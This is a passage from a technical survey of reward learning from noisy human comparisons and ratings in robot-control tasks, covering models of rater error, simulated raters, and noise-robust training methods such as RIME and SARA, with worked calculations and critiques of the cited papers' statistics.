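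In the reported tests, R4 had higher final returns than all four comparison methods on the other four tasks. The p-values for these comparisons are probably too small. The published means and spreads give these p-values only if each method has 50 values, but each method had five runs, and episodes from the same run are not independent. On Walker-walk, R4 finished at 737 and QPA at 627, with a reported p-value of 0.005. With five values per method and the same spreads, the p-value would be about 0.4.

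The older method's performance also varies between papers. It finished at 77 on Walker-walk in these experiments. On what appears to be the same task, it reached 606 to 798 in the RbRL 2.0 experiments, and 839 to 931 when Rose and colleagues varied k. The set-ups differ, including the learning algorithm, but the gap shows that R4's advantage depends heavily on the conditions under which the baseline is run. None of the experiments included an ordered-logit model, which would show whether R4's gain comes from ranking or from dropping the normalised return and its boundaries.

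R4's simulated rater also gave unusually detailed labels. On Walker-walk, it used 16 classes for the first 40 labels and 10 afterwards, and it made no errors. A label from 16 equally likely classes carries four bits of information, while a comparison without ties carries one.

### Ratings beside other kinds of feedback

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested ratings alongside five other types of simulated feedback in ten environments: six MuJoCo robots, one Meta-World task and three driving tasks. Besides ratings and comparisons, the simulated rater could demonstrate good behaviour, correct a clip by showing a better one, describe a group of similar states and actions by its average reward, or say which of two such groups was better.

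For ratings, the program divided the range of discounted returns into ten equally wide classes. It then trained the reward model by regression, minimizing the squared difference between the rating and the sum of predicted rewards. This loss treats the classes as evenly spaced numbers, which is correct in the simulation because equally wide classes make each rating a rounded, rescaled return. Human raters may not space their ratings evenly. The simulation also had five to ten times as many ratings as the experiments by White and colleagues, with 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps in each set.

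Under these conditions, other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the environments. This qualifies the 2017 result that regression on true returns did much worse than comparisons on robot tasks. Using ten classes limits the range of the targets, which may remove part of the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues blamed for the gap. Descriptions and preferences between descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did best on Swimmer. Descriptions had an advantage because each one contained the average hidden reward of a group of states, which no person could provide.

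Metz and colleagues also measured the correlation between each learned reward and the hidden one. It was high for ratings on the MuJoCo robots, but across feedback types it was a poor predictor of how well the trained policy would do. On Ant, reward models with high correlations still produced poor policies, while on Humanoid some models with low correlations came close to expert performance. Kharyal and colleagues report a similar case on Cheetah-run, where they measured how closely the learned and hidden rewards agreed in ranking the robot's behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. PEBBLE scored 0.88 and R4 0.60, but R4's policy finished with a return of 748, compared with 464 for PEBBLE's.

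When Metz and colleagues added random errors to the feedback, the correlation fell further for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. They drew the rating errors from a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale. They acknowledge that an error model based on measurements of real raters would be better.

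## What counts as a rating error

A label can only be wrong relative to a criterion. With a simulated rater, the criterion is the hidden reward, so a program can count the wrong labels exactly. A human rater applies a criterion that nobody has written down, and a label counts as noise only if it differs from the answer that criterion would give. Researchers use "noise" for four different things.

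- Random slips have nothing to do with the clips. The rater presses the wrong key or looks away, as often on easy pairs as on hard ones.
- Close calls lead to errors because the clips are almost equally good or look alike. The rater errs more often as the difference shrinks.
- A systematic bias pushes the labels in one direction. For instance, the rater means to judge the whole clip but mostly remembers its end.
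- A different criterion means that the rater wants something the hidden reward does not measure. The labels may then contradict the hidden reward without containing any errors.

Asking a rater the same question several times reveals slips and close calls, because the answers vary, and a majority vote removes many of the errors. A rater who is biased or uses a different criterion keeps giving the same answer, so repetition doesn't reveal the problem, and the extra labels only increase the reward model's confidence in that answer.

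### A fast but ugly gait

Suppose a robot runs fast with jerky, flailing limbs. The clip scores highly on the hidden reward, which depends mainly on speed, but a rater marks it down. If the rater changes the answer on a second viewing, the first label was probably a slip or a close call. If the rater marks down every such gait, two explanations remain. The rater may want speed but misjudge it because the movement looks out of control. Li and colleagues describe a similar mechanism, in which large variations in joint torques make a robot look unstable. Alternatively, the rater may judge the speed correctly but prefer a smoother gait.

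Both explanations lead to the same formula. Let U(A) be the ugliness of clip A and c the weight that the rater gives to it, whether by mistake or by choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [(R(A) − cU(A)) − (R(B) − cU(B))]))

In the running example, clip A has a return of 12 and clip B a return of 10. If A's ugliness lowers its score by 3 points and B is not ugly, the rater in effect compares 9 with 10 and picks A only 27% of the time at β = 1. The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with R − cU as the reward, so a reward model fitted to the labels will learn R − cU. We cannot tell from such labels, however many we collect, whether the rater misperceived the gait or disliked it.

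Telling a rating error from a difference in preference requires information from outside the labels. For example, a researcher could display the robot's speed next to the video. If the rater then changes their answer, they had misjudged the speed. If they keep it, they probably care about the gait. What counts as an error also depends on the instructions. Under the 2017 instruction to judge Hopper first by its movement to the right, rating the faster clip lower is an error. Without an instruction, the criterion is the rater's own preference, and the hidden reward can be wrong, as with the one-legged Walker. Disagreement with the hidden reward therefore measures label noise only if the raters were trying to apply the same criterion.

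### Formulas for slips and close calls

The Bradley–Terry model already models errors on close calls, because its error rate depends on the difference in returns, but modeling slips requires an extra term. In the table, p is the Bradley–Terry probability at β = 1.

| Model of the rater | P(A over B) | Returns 12 and 10 | Returns 20 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic choice | p | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Flips 10% of answers | 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
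| Answers at random 10% of the time | 0.9p + 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The last row is the correction Christiano and colleagues used. A random answer is right half the time, so answering at random 10% of the time has the same effect as flipping 5% of answers.

The extra term for random answers matters most when a label contradicts a large difference in predicted returns. Suppose the reward model predicts returns of 20 for one clip and 10 for another, and the rater picks the second. Under plain logistic choice, the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference in returns is almost 1, the largest possible value. If the formula includes the 10% chance of a random answer, the gradient is only 0.0008. The label then has little effect on training because a random answer is the more likely explanation for it.

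*B-Pref* instead applies the 10% correction to the labels, replacing a label y, which is 1 or 0, with 0.9y + 0.05. This technique, called label smoothing, does not have the same effect. For the same wrong answer, it leaves a gradient of 0.95. It also narrows the gap between the returns of a correctly labelled pair when that gap exceeds 2.9 points. In a test on Walker with 500 comparisons from a rater who made mistakes, label smoothing improved PEBBLE only marginally.

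### The simulated raters of B-Pref

*B-Pref* combines several kinds of error in one program, which handles each pair of clips as follows.

1. If both returns are below a skip threshold, the program discards the pair.
2. If the returns differ by less than an equality threshold, it reports a tie.
3. Otherwise, it draws an answer from the Bradley–Terry formula. In a clip of H steps, it multiplies the reward at step t by γ to the power H − t, so a γ below 1 gives more weight to the end of the clip.
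4. It flips the answer with probability ε.

A perfect rater has an infinite β, a γ of 1, and all other settings at zero. Each of the five imperfect raters differs from it in one setting. The table shows their answers to the running example when the current policy averages 12 points per clip.

| Rater | Changed setting | Answer for returns of 12 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | β = 1 | A with probability 0.88 |
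| Mistaken | ε = 0.1 | A with probability 0.90 |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Depends on when the reward came |
| Skipping | Skip threshold of 1.2 | A |
| Equal-preferring | Equality threshold of 1.2 | A |

Both thresholds are 10% of the current policy's average return, scaled to the length of a clip, so they rise as the policy improves. Once the average clip earns 30 points, both thresholds are 3, and the equal-preferring rater calls the same two clips a tie. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy comparisons, uses the same rule for its equal-preferring rater.

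The myopic rater has a systematic bias toward the end of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the total weight. Suppose clip A earns all of its 12 points in the first half and clip B earns all of its 10 points in the second half, both at a steady rate. The weighted returns are 0.32 for A and 3.71 for B, so the rater picks B every time, and asking again does not correct the error.

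*B-Pref* tested PEBBLE and a PPO-based version of the 2017 method with these raters on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs per setting. Both algorithms learned fairly efficiently from the perfect, skipping and equal-preferring raters, whose labels are never wrong, but often performed poorly with the mistaken and stochastic raters. The paper's discussion of these results gives no figures for how much each rater harmed performance and does not cover the myopic rater. According to Li and colleagues, the result shows that 10% noise is enough for poor performance.

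On Quadruped, the skipping and equal-preferring raters led to better results than the perfect one. *B-Pref* does not explain why. For the equal-preferring rater, a likely reason is that the perfect rater names a winner even when the returns differ by a hundredth of a point. Training then pushes the two predicted returns apart, whereas a tie keeps them close together.

Questions that ended in ties could still be useful. With a budget of 2,000 comparisons on Quadruped, selecting pairs on which the reward models were uncertain produced more ties than other selection methods, but it also produced better policies. A high share of ties may therefore be due to well-chosen questions rather than a poor rater.

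The stochastic rater has a weakness as a benchmark, because its error rate depends on the scale of the hidden reward. Multiplying every reward in a task by ten turns the returns of 12 and 10 into 120 and 100, and at β = 1 the chance of an error falls from 12% to about two in a billion. *B-Pref* adapts its two thresholds to each task's reward scale but keeps β at 1 throughout, so the same rater may err often on one task and almost never on another.

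Each of the five raters has one fault, and *B-Pref* acknowledges that perhaps none of them matches real human behaviour exactly. A rater can also have more than one fault. In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2023) created 100 different simulated raters by drawing their settings at random.

### Errors in ratings

For ratings, a shift to an adjacent class is the natural counterpart of a flipped comparison. With probability ε, the rater places the clip one class too high or too low. With three classes and ε = 0.1, the rater labels a neutral clip "bad" 5% of the time and "good" 5% of the time. A bad clip's rating can only shift up, so the rater labels it "neutral" 10% of the time.

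One such shift does limited damage. In the earlier example, the rater should call five of the ten clips bad, three neutral and two good. If the rater calls one bad clip neutral, the labels no longer rank it below the three neutral clips. They also rank it above the other four bad clips, which may or may not be right, but not above any clip from a better class. If the rater calls the same clip good, the labels rank it above all three neutral clips, which reverses three correct orderings.

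The ordered logit accounts for rating errors on close calls. These errors become more likely as a clip's return approaches a threshold, and they mostly land in the adjacent class. Suppose the threshold between "neutral" and "good" is 11, and no other threshold is near. Clip A, with a return of 12, is then rated good with probability 0.73, and clip B, with a return of 10, with probability 0.27. If the two errors are independent, the ratings put A above B 53% of the time, give both clips the same class 39% of the time, and put B above A 7% of the time. A direct comparison at β = 1 always gives an order, which is wrong 12% of the time. On close pairs like this one, ratings lose information mainly by putting both clips in the same class.

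### Feature-dependent noise

A rater's errors may also depend on what the clips look like. Li and colleagues define feature-dependent noise through a noise function N(A, B), which is the probability that the rater flips the correct answer for a given pair:

P_noisy(A over B) = (1 − N(A, B)) × P(A over B) + N(A, B) × P(B over A)

If N is always 0.1, this is the flipping model from the earlier table. Li and colleagues call such constant noise uniform and propose four main alternatives. Their experiments set the overall share of wrong labels at 10, 20, 30 or 40%, so the kinds of noise differ mainly in which labels are wrong.

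**Similarity noise** makes errors more likely when two clips resemble each other. One version is

N(A, B) = min(1, 1 / ‖A − B‖²)

where ‖A − B‖ is the distance between the clips, each treated as one long list of states and actions. On Cheetah, this list has 1,150 numbers. A second version first compresses each clip with a neural network, to 128 numbers on Cheetah, and measures the distance between the compressed clips. If the squared distance is 4, a rater who would otherwise be perfect picks the better clip 75% of the time. *B-Pref* assumes that a rater reports a tie when two returns are close, but Li and colleagues object that non-experts may not notice when clips are similar.

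The formula sets the error rate too high for very similar clips. At a distance of 1 or less, N is 1, so the rater gives the wrong answer every time, which is only possible if the rater can tell the clips apart. A rater who could not tell them apart would guess and be right half the time.

**Feature-magnitude noise** depends on a chosen set of features, such as the joint torques in the walking and running tasks. Let Δ be the average size of these features in clip A minus their average size in clip B. The noise function is

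N(A, B) = σ(β × log(1 + |Δ|) × sign(Δ))

where σ is the logistic function and β is a scaling constant, which Li and colleagues set to 1. It is not the rationality coefficient. The printed formula has "sin" in place of "sign", but the text describes a sign function.

This formula does not match its description. Li and colleagues intend errors to become more likely as the clips differ more in torque, and they assume that N(A, B) equals N(B, A). But the formula flips half the labels when the torques are equal. It flips two-thirds when Δ is 1, and one-third when the clips swap places and Δ becomes −1. The flip probabilities for the two orders always add up to 1, so the formula flips half of all labels if the order of the clips is random. The experiments with 10% noise must therefore have used the function in some other way, perhaps only to choose which labels to flip.

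Even a corrected version would not describe a rater who dislikes an ugly gait, because a flip reverses the correct answer regardless of which clip has the larger torques. If the jerky clip is slower, a flip makes the rater prefer it. Modeling a consistent dislike of jerky movement requires a penalty like cU, which always counts against the jerkier clip.

**Margin-dependent noise** targets pairs for which the reward model predicts almost equal returns:

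N(A, B) = 1 if |R̂(A) − R̂(B)| < t, and 0 otherwise

Here R̂ is the return predicted by the reward model, and the threshold t is set so that the chosen share of labels is wrong. With a threshold of 3, predicted returns of 12 and 10 always lead to a wrong label, and predicted returns of 14 and 10 never do. This is more a stress test than a model of a human rater, since raters do not know the reward model's predictions. Which labels are wrong also changes as the reward model changes during training.

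**Hybrid noise** combines a score for the clips' features with a score for the reward model's uncertainty:

score = α × feature score + (1 − α) × uncertainty score

The noise depends only on the features at α = 1 and on the margin at α = 0. Li and colleagues set α to 0.5 for the similarity hybrid. For the magnitude hybrid, they tried several values and chose one for each task and noise rate, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9. They call these values optimal, which suggests that they looked for the most damaging mixture, so their results may overstate the harm an untuned mixture would do. In their tests, feature-dependent noise often harmed a method designed for uniform noise more than uniform noise did, though not on every task.

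All four are assumptions about how raters err, and Li and colleagues leave studies of human raters to future work. They examined the errors of AI models that process images instead. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave the wrong answer for 45.8% of pairs, mostly when the two images looked alike. The policy still learned from these labels, but it failed when the same share of errors was spread uniformly across pairs. The percentage of wrong labels is therefore a poor measure of harm without information about which labels are wrong.

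### Raters who judge by regret

The error models so far assume that a rater tries to compare the summed rewards of two clips. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people instead judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. In the paper's example, one car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while another scrapes the wall but avoids a crash. The first clip has the higher summed reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

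Let V(s) be the highest return that any policy can expect from state s onwards. If chance plays no part in the task, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

where R is the clip's return. A clip with only optimal actions has zero regret. The probability of a preference again follows a logistic function:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Suppose clips A and B show a Hopper, and both start in a state worth 100 points. Clip A earns 12 points but ends with the robot off balance, in a state worth 85. Clip B earns 10 points and ends in a stable state worth 89. The regret is 100 − (12 + 85) = 3 for A and 100 − (10 + 89) = 1 for B. A rater who judges by regret prefers A with probability 0.12, while a model based on summed reward predicts 0.88. A researcher who assumes that raters judge by summed reward would record most of this rater's answers as errors.

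A myopic rater, who has forgotten the start of the clip, might also prefer B if its last few steps looked better. The rater who judges by regret is instead thinking about what happens after the clip ends. Instructions can discourage this. Under the 2017 instruction to consider only what happened in the clip, raters should ignore the value of the final state.

When chance affects the outcome, Knox and colleagues calculate regret by adding up the expected return that each action in the clip gives up compared with the best action. Regret then measures the quality of the decisions rather than luck, so buying a lottery ticket has the same regret whether or not the ticket wins.

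Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret, covering every possible pair of clips, identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. In their proof, the comparisons rank all clips by regret. The clips at the top have zero regret and contain exactly the actions that are optimal in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the comparisons must put the same clips at the top, so it has the same optimal actions.

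Comparisons based on summed reward do not have this guarantee. One reason is the missing constant, which matters when episodes can end early. Another is that even error-free labels contain only the order of the returns. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. A perfect rater ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss last in both cases, so the labels are the same even though the better action differs.

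A rater's errors can reveal how much two clips differ in return. A perfect rater always prefers the clip with the higher return, whether the returns are 12 and 10 or 100 and 10. A Bradley–Terry rater with β = 1 picks the better clip 88% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. This works only if the errors follow the assumed formula. Slips that are equally common on all pairs reveal nothing about the size of the difference.

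Knox and colleagues tested the regret model on people with a game in which a van moves across a grid of 100 cells. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. They recruited participants online, taught them the rewards as amounts of money, and removed those who understood the task poorly. This left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward, and 0.69 for a coin toss, so both models left much of the variation in the answers unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that led to a better position.

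Reward functions fitted with the regret model also led to near-optimal policies more often when there were few comparisons. With larger sets of comparisons, both models always produced near-optimal policies, although the regret model usually still did slightly better.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to continuous control. The participants knew the rewards and could see the whole map, but few people know the best way for a Hopper to recover its balance. Calculating regret also requires the value of the best policy under each candidate reward function, which takes a lot of computation to find. Knox and colleagues used an approximation and a reward function that was linear in a few known features.

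A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), analyses the case where people judge by regret but researchers fit the usual model. The fitted function then approximates the optimal advantage, which is the expected return of an action minus that of the best action in the same state. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one, so a policy that maximises the fitted function is still optimal if the fit is exact and all episodes have the same length. If episodes can end early, the missing constant can again change the best policy.

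### Assuming the wrong rationality coefficient

A researcher can also choose the right kind of formula but the wrong β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. To show why, the table gives the probability that the true reward function in the running example, with returns of 12 and 10, assigns to each answer.

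| Assumed β | Rater picks A | Rater picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Raising β from 1 to 5 adds little support for the true reward function when the rater answers correctly. When the rater makes a mistake, the same increase makes the true function about 2,600 times less probable, and the learner favors another function that explains the mistake. If the rater never makes mistakes, the true function fits the answers best at any β, so a low estimate does less harm than a high one. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it.

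The main experiments used small grid worlds and a fixed list of 1,000 candidate reward functions. Simulated people first gave five answers for each of four known reward functions, and the program used these answers to estimate β. It then inferred an unknown reward function from five more answers. When the feedback was very noisy, the estimated β gave much better results than the default of 1 and did nearly as well as the true value.

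An error in β mattered in the grid worlds because the list of candidate rewards fixed the reward's scale. When the scale is free, comparisons determine only the product of β and the reward, so a wrong β just rescales the fitted reward. In continuous control, limits on the network's output or penalties on large weights can also restrict the scale. A single β also cannot fit two kinds of feedback, or two raters, with different error rates.

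Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases demonstrating the task. Estimating β helped when these people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, it often performed much worse than a method given the exact bias. A lower β makes the learner give the feedback less weight, but it does not correct the direction of the error.

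In a study with seven people, slippery controls made demonstrations difficult to give, and estimating β improved learning from them. Estimating β made little difference for comparisons, because the participants answered those almost perfectly.

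## Training when some labels are wrong

A researcher with a thousand labeled comparisons rarely knows which labels are wrong, and collecting several labels for every comparison would use up the label budget. The methods below use only the clips and labels, unlike methods that model each rater separately.

### How a reward model memorises errors

Suppose 100 comparisons each show one Hopper that stays up and one that falls, and a random 30 of the labels favour the fall. A reward model that makes the same prediction for all 100 pairs minimises its loss by giving the upright clip a 0.7 probability of being preferred. The 70 correct labels then each have a gradient of 0.3 in one direction and the 30 wrong labels each have a gradient of 0.7 in the other, so the two totals of 21 cancel. The upright clip still gets the higher return, so random errors below 50% narrow the gap between the two returns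 but do not reverse their order.

The average loss at this point is 0.61, and a flexible network can reduce it further by memorising labels. If a mislabelled clip happens to contain an unusual joint angle, the network can use that angle to fit the wrong label. This can bring the loss close to zero, but what the network learns about joint angles has nothing to do with hopping. A neural network with many thousands of weights can often fit 1,000 arbitrary labels, whereas a linear reward function on Cheetah cannot, because it has only 23 weights, one for each number in the state and action.

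*RIME* builds on earlier findings that deep networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise noise. In the Hopper example, all predictions start near 0.5, so every label has a gradient of about 0.5 and the 70 correct labels outweigh the 30 wrong ones. Once the network has learned the shared pattern, the wrong labels have the largest gradients. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) shows that the ratio between the gradients of a wrong and a correct label on the same pair grows exponentially with the difference in predicted returns, from about 7 at a difference of 2 to about 22,000 at a difference of 10. Most of this growth comes from the correct label's gradient shrinking towards zero.

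### How online training compounds the damage

With online feedback, the policy trains on the flawed reward model while raters are still giving labels. If the model gives too much reward to a movement, the policy learns to make that movement more often. The next clips come from this policy, so the wrong labels also affect which clips the raters see. A policy that has learned little produces clips that are all poor in similar ways, which makes them hard to compare.

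*RIME* reports that when 30% of the labels were wrong, PEBBLE's performance on Walker and Quadruped dropped sharply at the end of unsupervised pre-training. PEBBLE keeps the pre-trained policy at this point but resets the Q-network, which estimates the future return of each action. The new Q-network learns from a reward model trained on only a few noisy labels, and its poor estimates make the policy lose what it gained in pre-training.

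New feedback can also correct an error. Once the policy exploits a wrongly rewarded movement, raters see it and can rate it lower. But this uses up labels, and a Walker run in these experiments had only ten rounds of labeling.

### RIME: sorting labels by their loss

RIME builds on PEBBLE and uses the reward model's predictions to decide which labels to trust. It computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the prediction. When the rater picks a winner, this divergence equals the ordinary loss, −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of the rater's answer.

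The threshold comes from a short argument. Assume that the model's loss on correct labels is at most ρ. It then gives the correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong answer. The loss of a wrong label is therefore at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, correct labels have a loss of at most 0.1 and wrong ones a loss of at least 2.35. The argument holds only if the model predicts the true answer well even for mislabelled pairs, so it fails if the model has already memorised the wrong labels.

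The threshold that RIME uses has an extra term:

τ = −ln ρ + αρ + βs

Here ρ is the largest loss among the labels trusted at the previous update, α is 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the divergences. The last term adds tolerance, because a changing policy produces unfamiliar clips on which even correct labels can have a high loss. The multiplier β starts at 3 and falls steadily to 1, which makes the filter stricter over time.

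At each update of the reward model, the program sorts the labels into three groups.

1. It trains on labels with a loss below τ as they stand.
2. It flips labels with a loss above 3 ln 10, or 6.9, and trains on the flipped versions. The model gives these labels a probability of less than one in a thousand.
3. It leaves out the labels in between. They can return at a later update if their loss falls.

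With ρ = 0.1, s = 0.5 and β = 3, the threshold is 3.85. The table shows what happens when the rater prefers clip B but the model predicts a higher return for clip A.

| Predicted returns of A and B | Loss of the label | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 10 | 2.13 | Train on it |
| 15 and 10 | 5.01 | Leave it out |
| 20 and 10 | 10.00 | Flip it |

A filter of this kind can reinforce its own mistakes. If it discards a correct label, the reward model becomes less accurate, and the filter may discard more correct labels at the next update. RIME therefore uses a warm start, in which the reward model learns during pre-training to predict the novelty reward, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. When the labels arrive, the program keeps the policy, the Q-network and this reward model. The model cannot yet distinguish good hopping from bad, because it has only learned to predict novelty, but the policy's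 reward no longer changes abruptly.

### RIME's results by error rate

The main experiments used three DeepMind tasks and three Meta-World tasks, with a simulated rater that flipped between 10% and 30% of its answers. The table shows RIME's average results over five runs with a fixed number of labels, measured by return on the DeepMind tasks and success rate on the Meta-World tasks.

| Task | Labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the labels |
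|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped | 2,000 | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |
| Hammer | 20,000 | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% | not given |

Doubling the number of labels did not make up for raising the error rate from 10% to 30%. One reason is that noisier labels carry less information. A comparison with two equally likely answers carries one bit if it is always correct, 0.53 bits if a random 10% of the answers are wrong, and only 0.12 bits at 30%. On Walker, 1,000 labels at 30% therefore carry at most 119 bits, less than half the 266 bits in 500 labels at 10%, and no filter can recover the missing information.

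With noisy labels, RIME did better than PEBBLE on most tasks. Averaged over five error rates, with ten runs at each, it scored 838 against PEBBLE's 692 on Walker and 416 against 209 on Quadruped. Its success rate was 86% against 50% on Button Press, 52% against 19% on Sweep Into and 42% against 26% on Hammer. On Cheetah the two methods scored about the same, at 602 and 605. RIME also scored higher on Walker when the labels had no errors, 959 against 877, so part of its advantage does not come from removing errors.

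Removing one component at a time showed that the components depend on each other. On Walker with 30% errors, PEBBLE scored 431, the warm start alone 483, the filter alone 457, and the full method 741. With 10% errors, the filter without the warm start scored 688, below PEBBLE's 749, but this difference was smaller than the spread between runs. On Button Press, which had 20 times as many labels, the filter alone raised the success rate from 22% to 65%.

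*RIME* also compares the method with four general techniques for noisy labels, each added to PEBBLE, at an error rate of 30%.

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Mean absolute error | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 548 | 234 | 36% | 20% |
| Adaptive denoising | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
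| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Label smoothing barely helped, which is consistent with its gradient of 0.95 when the model confidently disagrees with a label. Mean absolute error uses 1 − p as the loss, where p is again the predicted probability of the rater's answer. Its gradient is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model is almost certain that the label is wrong. Truncated cross-entropy keeps only the first four terms of a series for −ln p, which limits the loss on any label to about 2.08.

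Adaptive denoising drops the labels with the highest losses, up to a fixed share of the data. It came close to RIME on Quadruped and Button Press, where the differences were small compared with the spread across five runs. The experiments set the maximum share at 30%, the true error rate, which a researcher with real labels would have to guess. RIME has more constants to set, but the experiments kept most of them the same for all tasks and error rates.

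### Mixing labels and teaching between models

Label mixing, or mixup, blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportion. Heo and colleagues apply it to comparisons in a method called MCP. The program does not have to decide which labels are wrong. Mixing 70% of a pair correctly labelled 1 with 30% of a pair wrongly labelled 0 gives a target of 0.7. The wrong label appears in many such blends with different partners, so the network cannot easily fit it as an isolated case. Mixing also dilutes the correct labels, and a blend of two clips may contain postures the robot could never take.

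TREND (Huang and colleagues, 2025) also selects labels, but uses several reward models to do it. A single model that selects its own training data tends to reinforce its own mistakes. In co-teaching, a technique from image classification, one network trains on the examples that another classifies as clean. The two start from different random weights and memorise different errors, so each can filter out some of the errors the other misses. According to Li and colleagues, TREND applies this to three reward models and is robust to error rates of up to 40%, but it also needs demonstrations of the task. These show good behaviour regardless of label errors, so the 40% figure isn't directly comparable with results from methods that use only labels. Li and colleagues didn't test TREND themselves because no public code was available.

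### SARA: reward as similarity to preferred clips

Rajaram and colleagues designed Similarity as Reward Alignment (SARA) for offline feedback, where raters cannot be asked new questions in rounds, as they are in RIME. SARA does not use the Bradley–Terry model.

1. The program splits up the pairs. It puts every winning clip in a preferred set and every losing clip in a non-preferred set, and it puts tied clips in both.
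2. A neural network turns each clip into a vector.
3. The program divides each set at random into two halves, and a second network summarises each half in a single vector.
4. Training pulls together the two summaries from the same set and pushes apart summaries from different sets. The program reshuffles the halves in every pass through the data.
5. After training, the program summarises the whole preferred set in one fixed vector, z\*.

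The reward at step t is then

r(t) = cos(z(t), z\*)

where z(t) is the vector for the robot's behaviour up to that step. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A wrong label puts two clips in the wrong sets, but each set holds hundreds of clips, so the error has little effect on the summary. The reshuffling also makes it hard for the network to memorise particular pairs. In one Hopper dataset, several clips that raters had preferred despite a low hidden reward ended up far from z\*.

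Splitting the pairs causes problems even when every label is correct. The preferred set can include a fall that was compared with a clumsier fall, and the non-preferred set can include an excellent run that was compared with a faster one. The reward also measures resemblance to existing clips, so a policy that moves better than all of them may not get a higher reward.

Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on D4RL recordings with 100 to 500 labelled pairs per dataset, and flipped 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels that were not ties. Most of the labels came from people, so the flips added to any errors already there. After fitting the rewards, they trained policies with implicit Q-learning, an offline algorithm. They compared SARA with Preference Transformer, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, with and without adaptive denoising, and with DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward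 model. The table shows scores averaged over six datasets, where 100 corresponds to an expert.

| Labels flipped | SARA | Preference Transformer | With adaptive denoising | DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 77 | 75 | 70 |
| 10% | 78 | 77 | 74 | 68 |
| 20% | 78 | 67 | 71 | 55 |
| 40% | 71 | 61 | 64 | 52 |

SARA's average hardly changed at error rates up to 20%. It did better than each alternative in a signed-rank test over the 24 combinations of dataset and error rate (p < 0.01). These p-values are probably too small, because the test treats the combinations as independent although each dataset appears four times.

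Policies trained on the hidden reward averaged only 76 on the same datasets, so a high score here is weak evidence of an accurate reward. Correlation with the hidden reward separates the methods more clearly. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 20% on a Walker2d dataset that includes expert behaviour, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.81 for SARA and from 0.50 to 0.11 for Preference Transformer. Yet at 20%, the two methods' policies scored almost the same, at 108 and 109.

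To test whether the set summaries matter, Rajaram and colleagues replaced them with a version that contrasts individual clips and then fits a Bradley–Terry reward. With 20% of labels flipped, this change lowered the score from 83 to 64 on a Hopper dataset of mixed quality and from 76 to 57 on a similar Walker2d dataset. On the two datasets with many expert recordings, the replacement did slightly better than SARA.

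### What noise does to ratings

A similar averaging effect protects R4, the rating method that compares predicted ranks with class numbers. Kharyal and colleagues analyse its squared-error loss when the ratings are noisy. Let R be the predicted rank of a clip, c the class number that the rater gives it, and μ the average of c over the rater's possible answers. Writing R − c as (R − μ) + (μ − c) and squaring gives three terms. The cross term averages to zero, which leaves

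E[(R − c)²] = (R − μ)² + Var(c)

The variance does not depend on the reward model, so the expected loss is lowest at R = μ. Minimizing squared error therefore fits the model to the average observed rating, and the model can learn the correct order as long as clips in better classes have higher average ratings.

Suppose clips are rated 0 (bad), 1 (neutral) or 2 (good), and the rater shifts 40% of the ratings to an adjacent class. Bad clips then average 0.4, neutral clips 1 and good clips 1.6, so the order is still correct. But if the rater dislikes jerky movement and rates fast, jerky clips as bad 60% of the time and good otherwise, those clips average 0.8, below the neutral ones.

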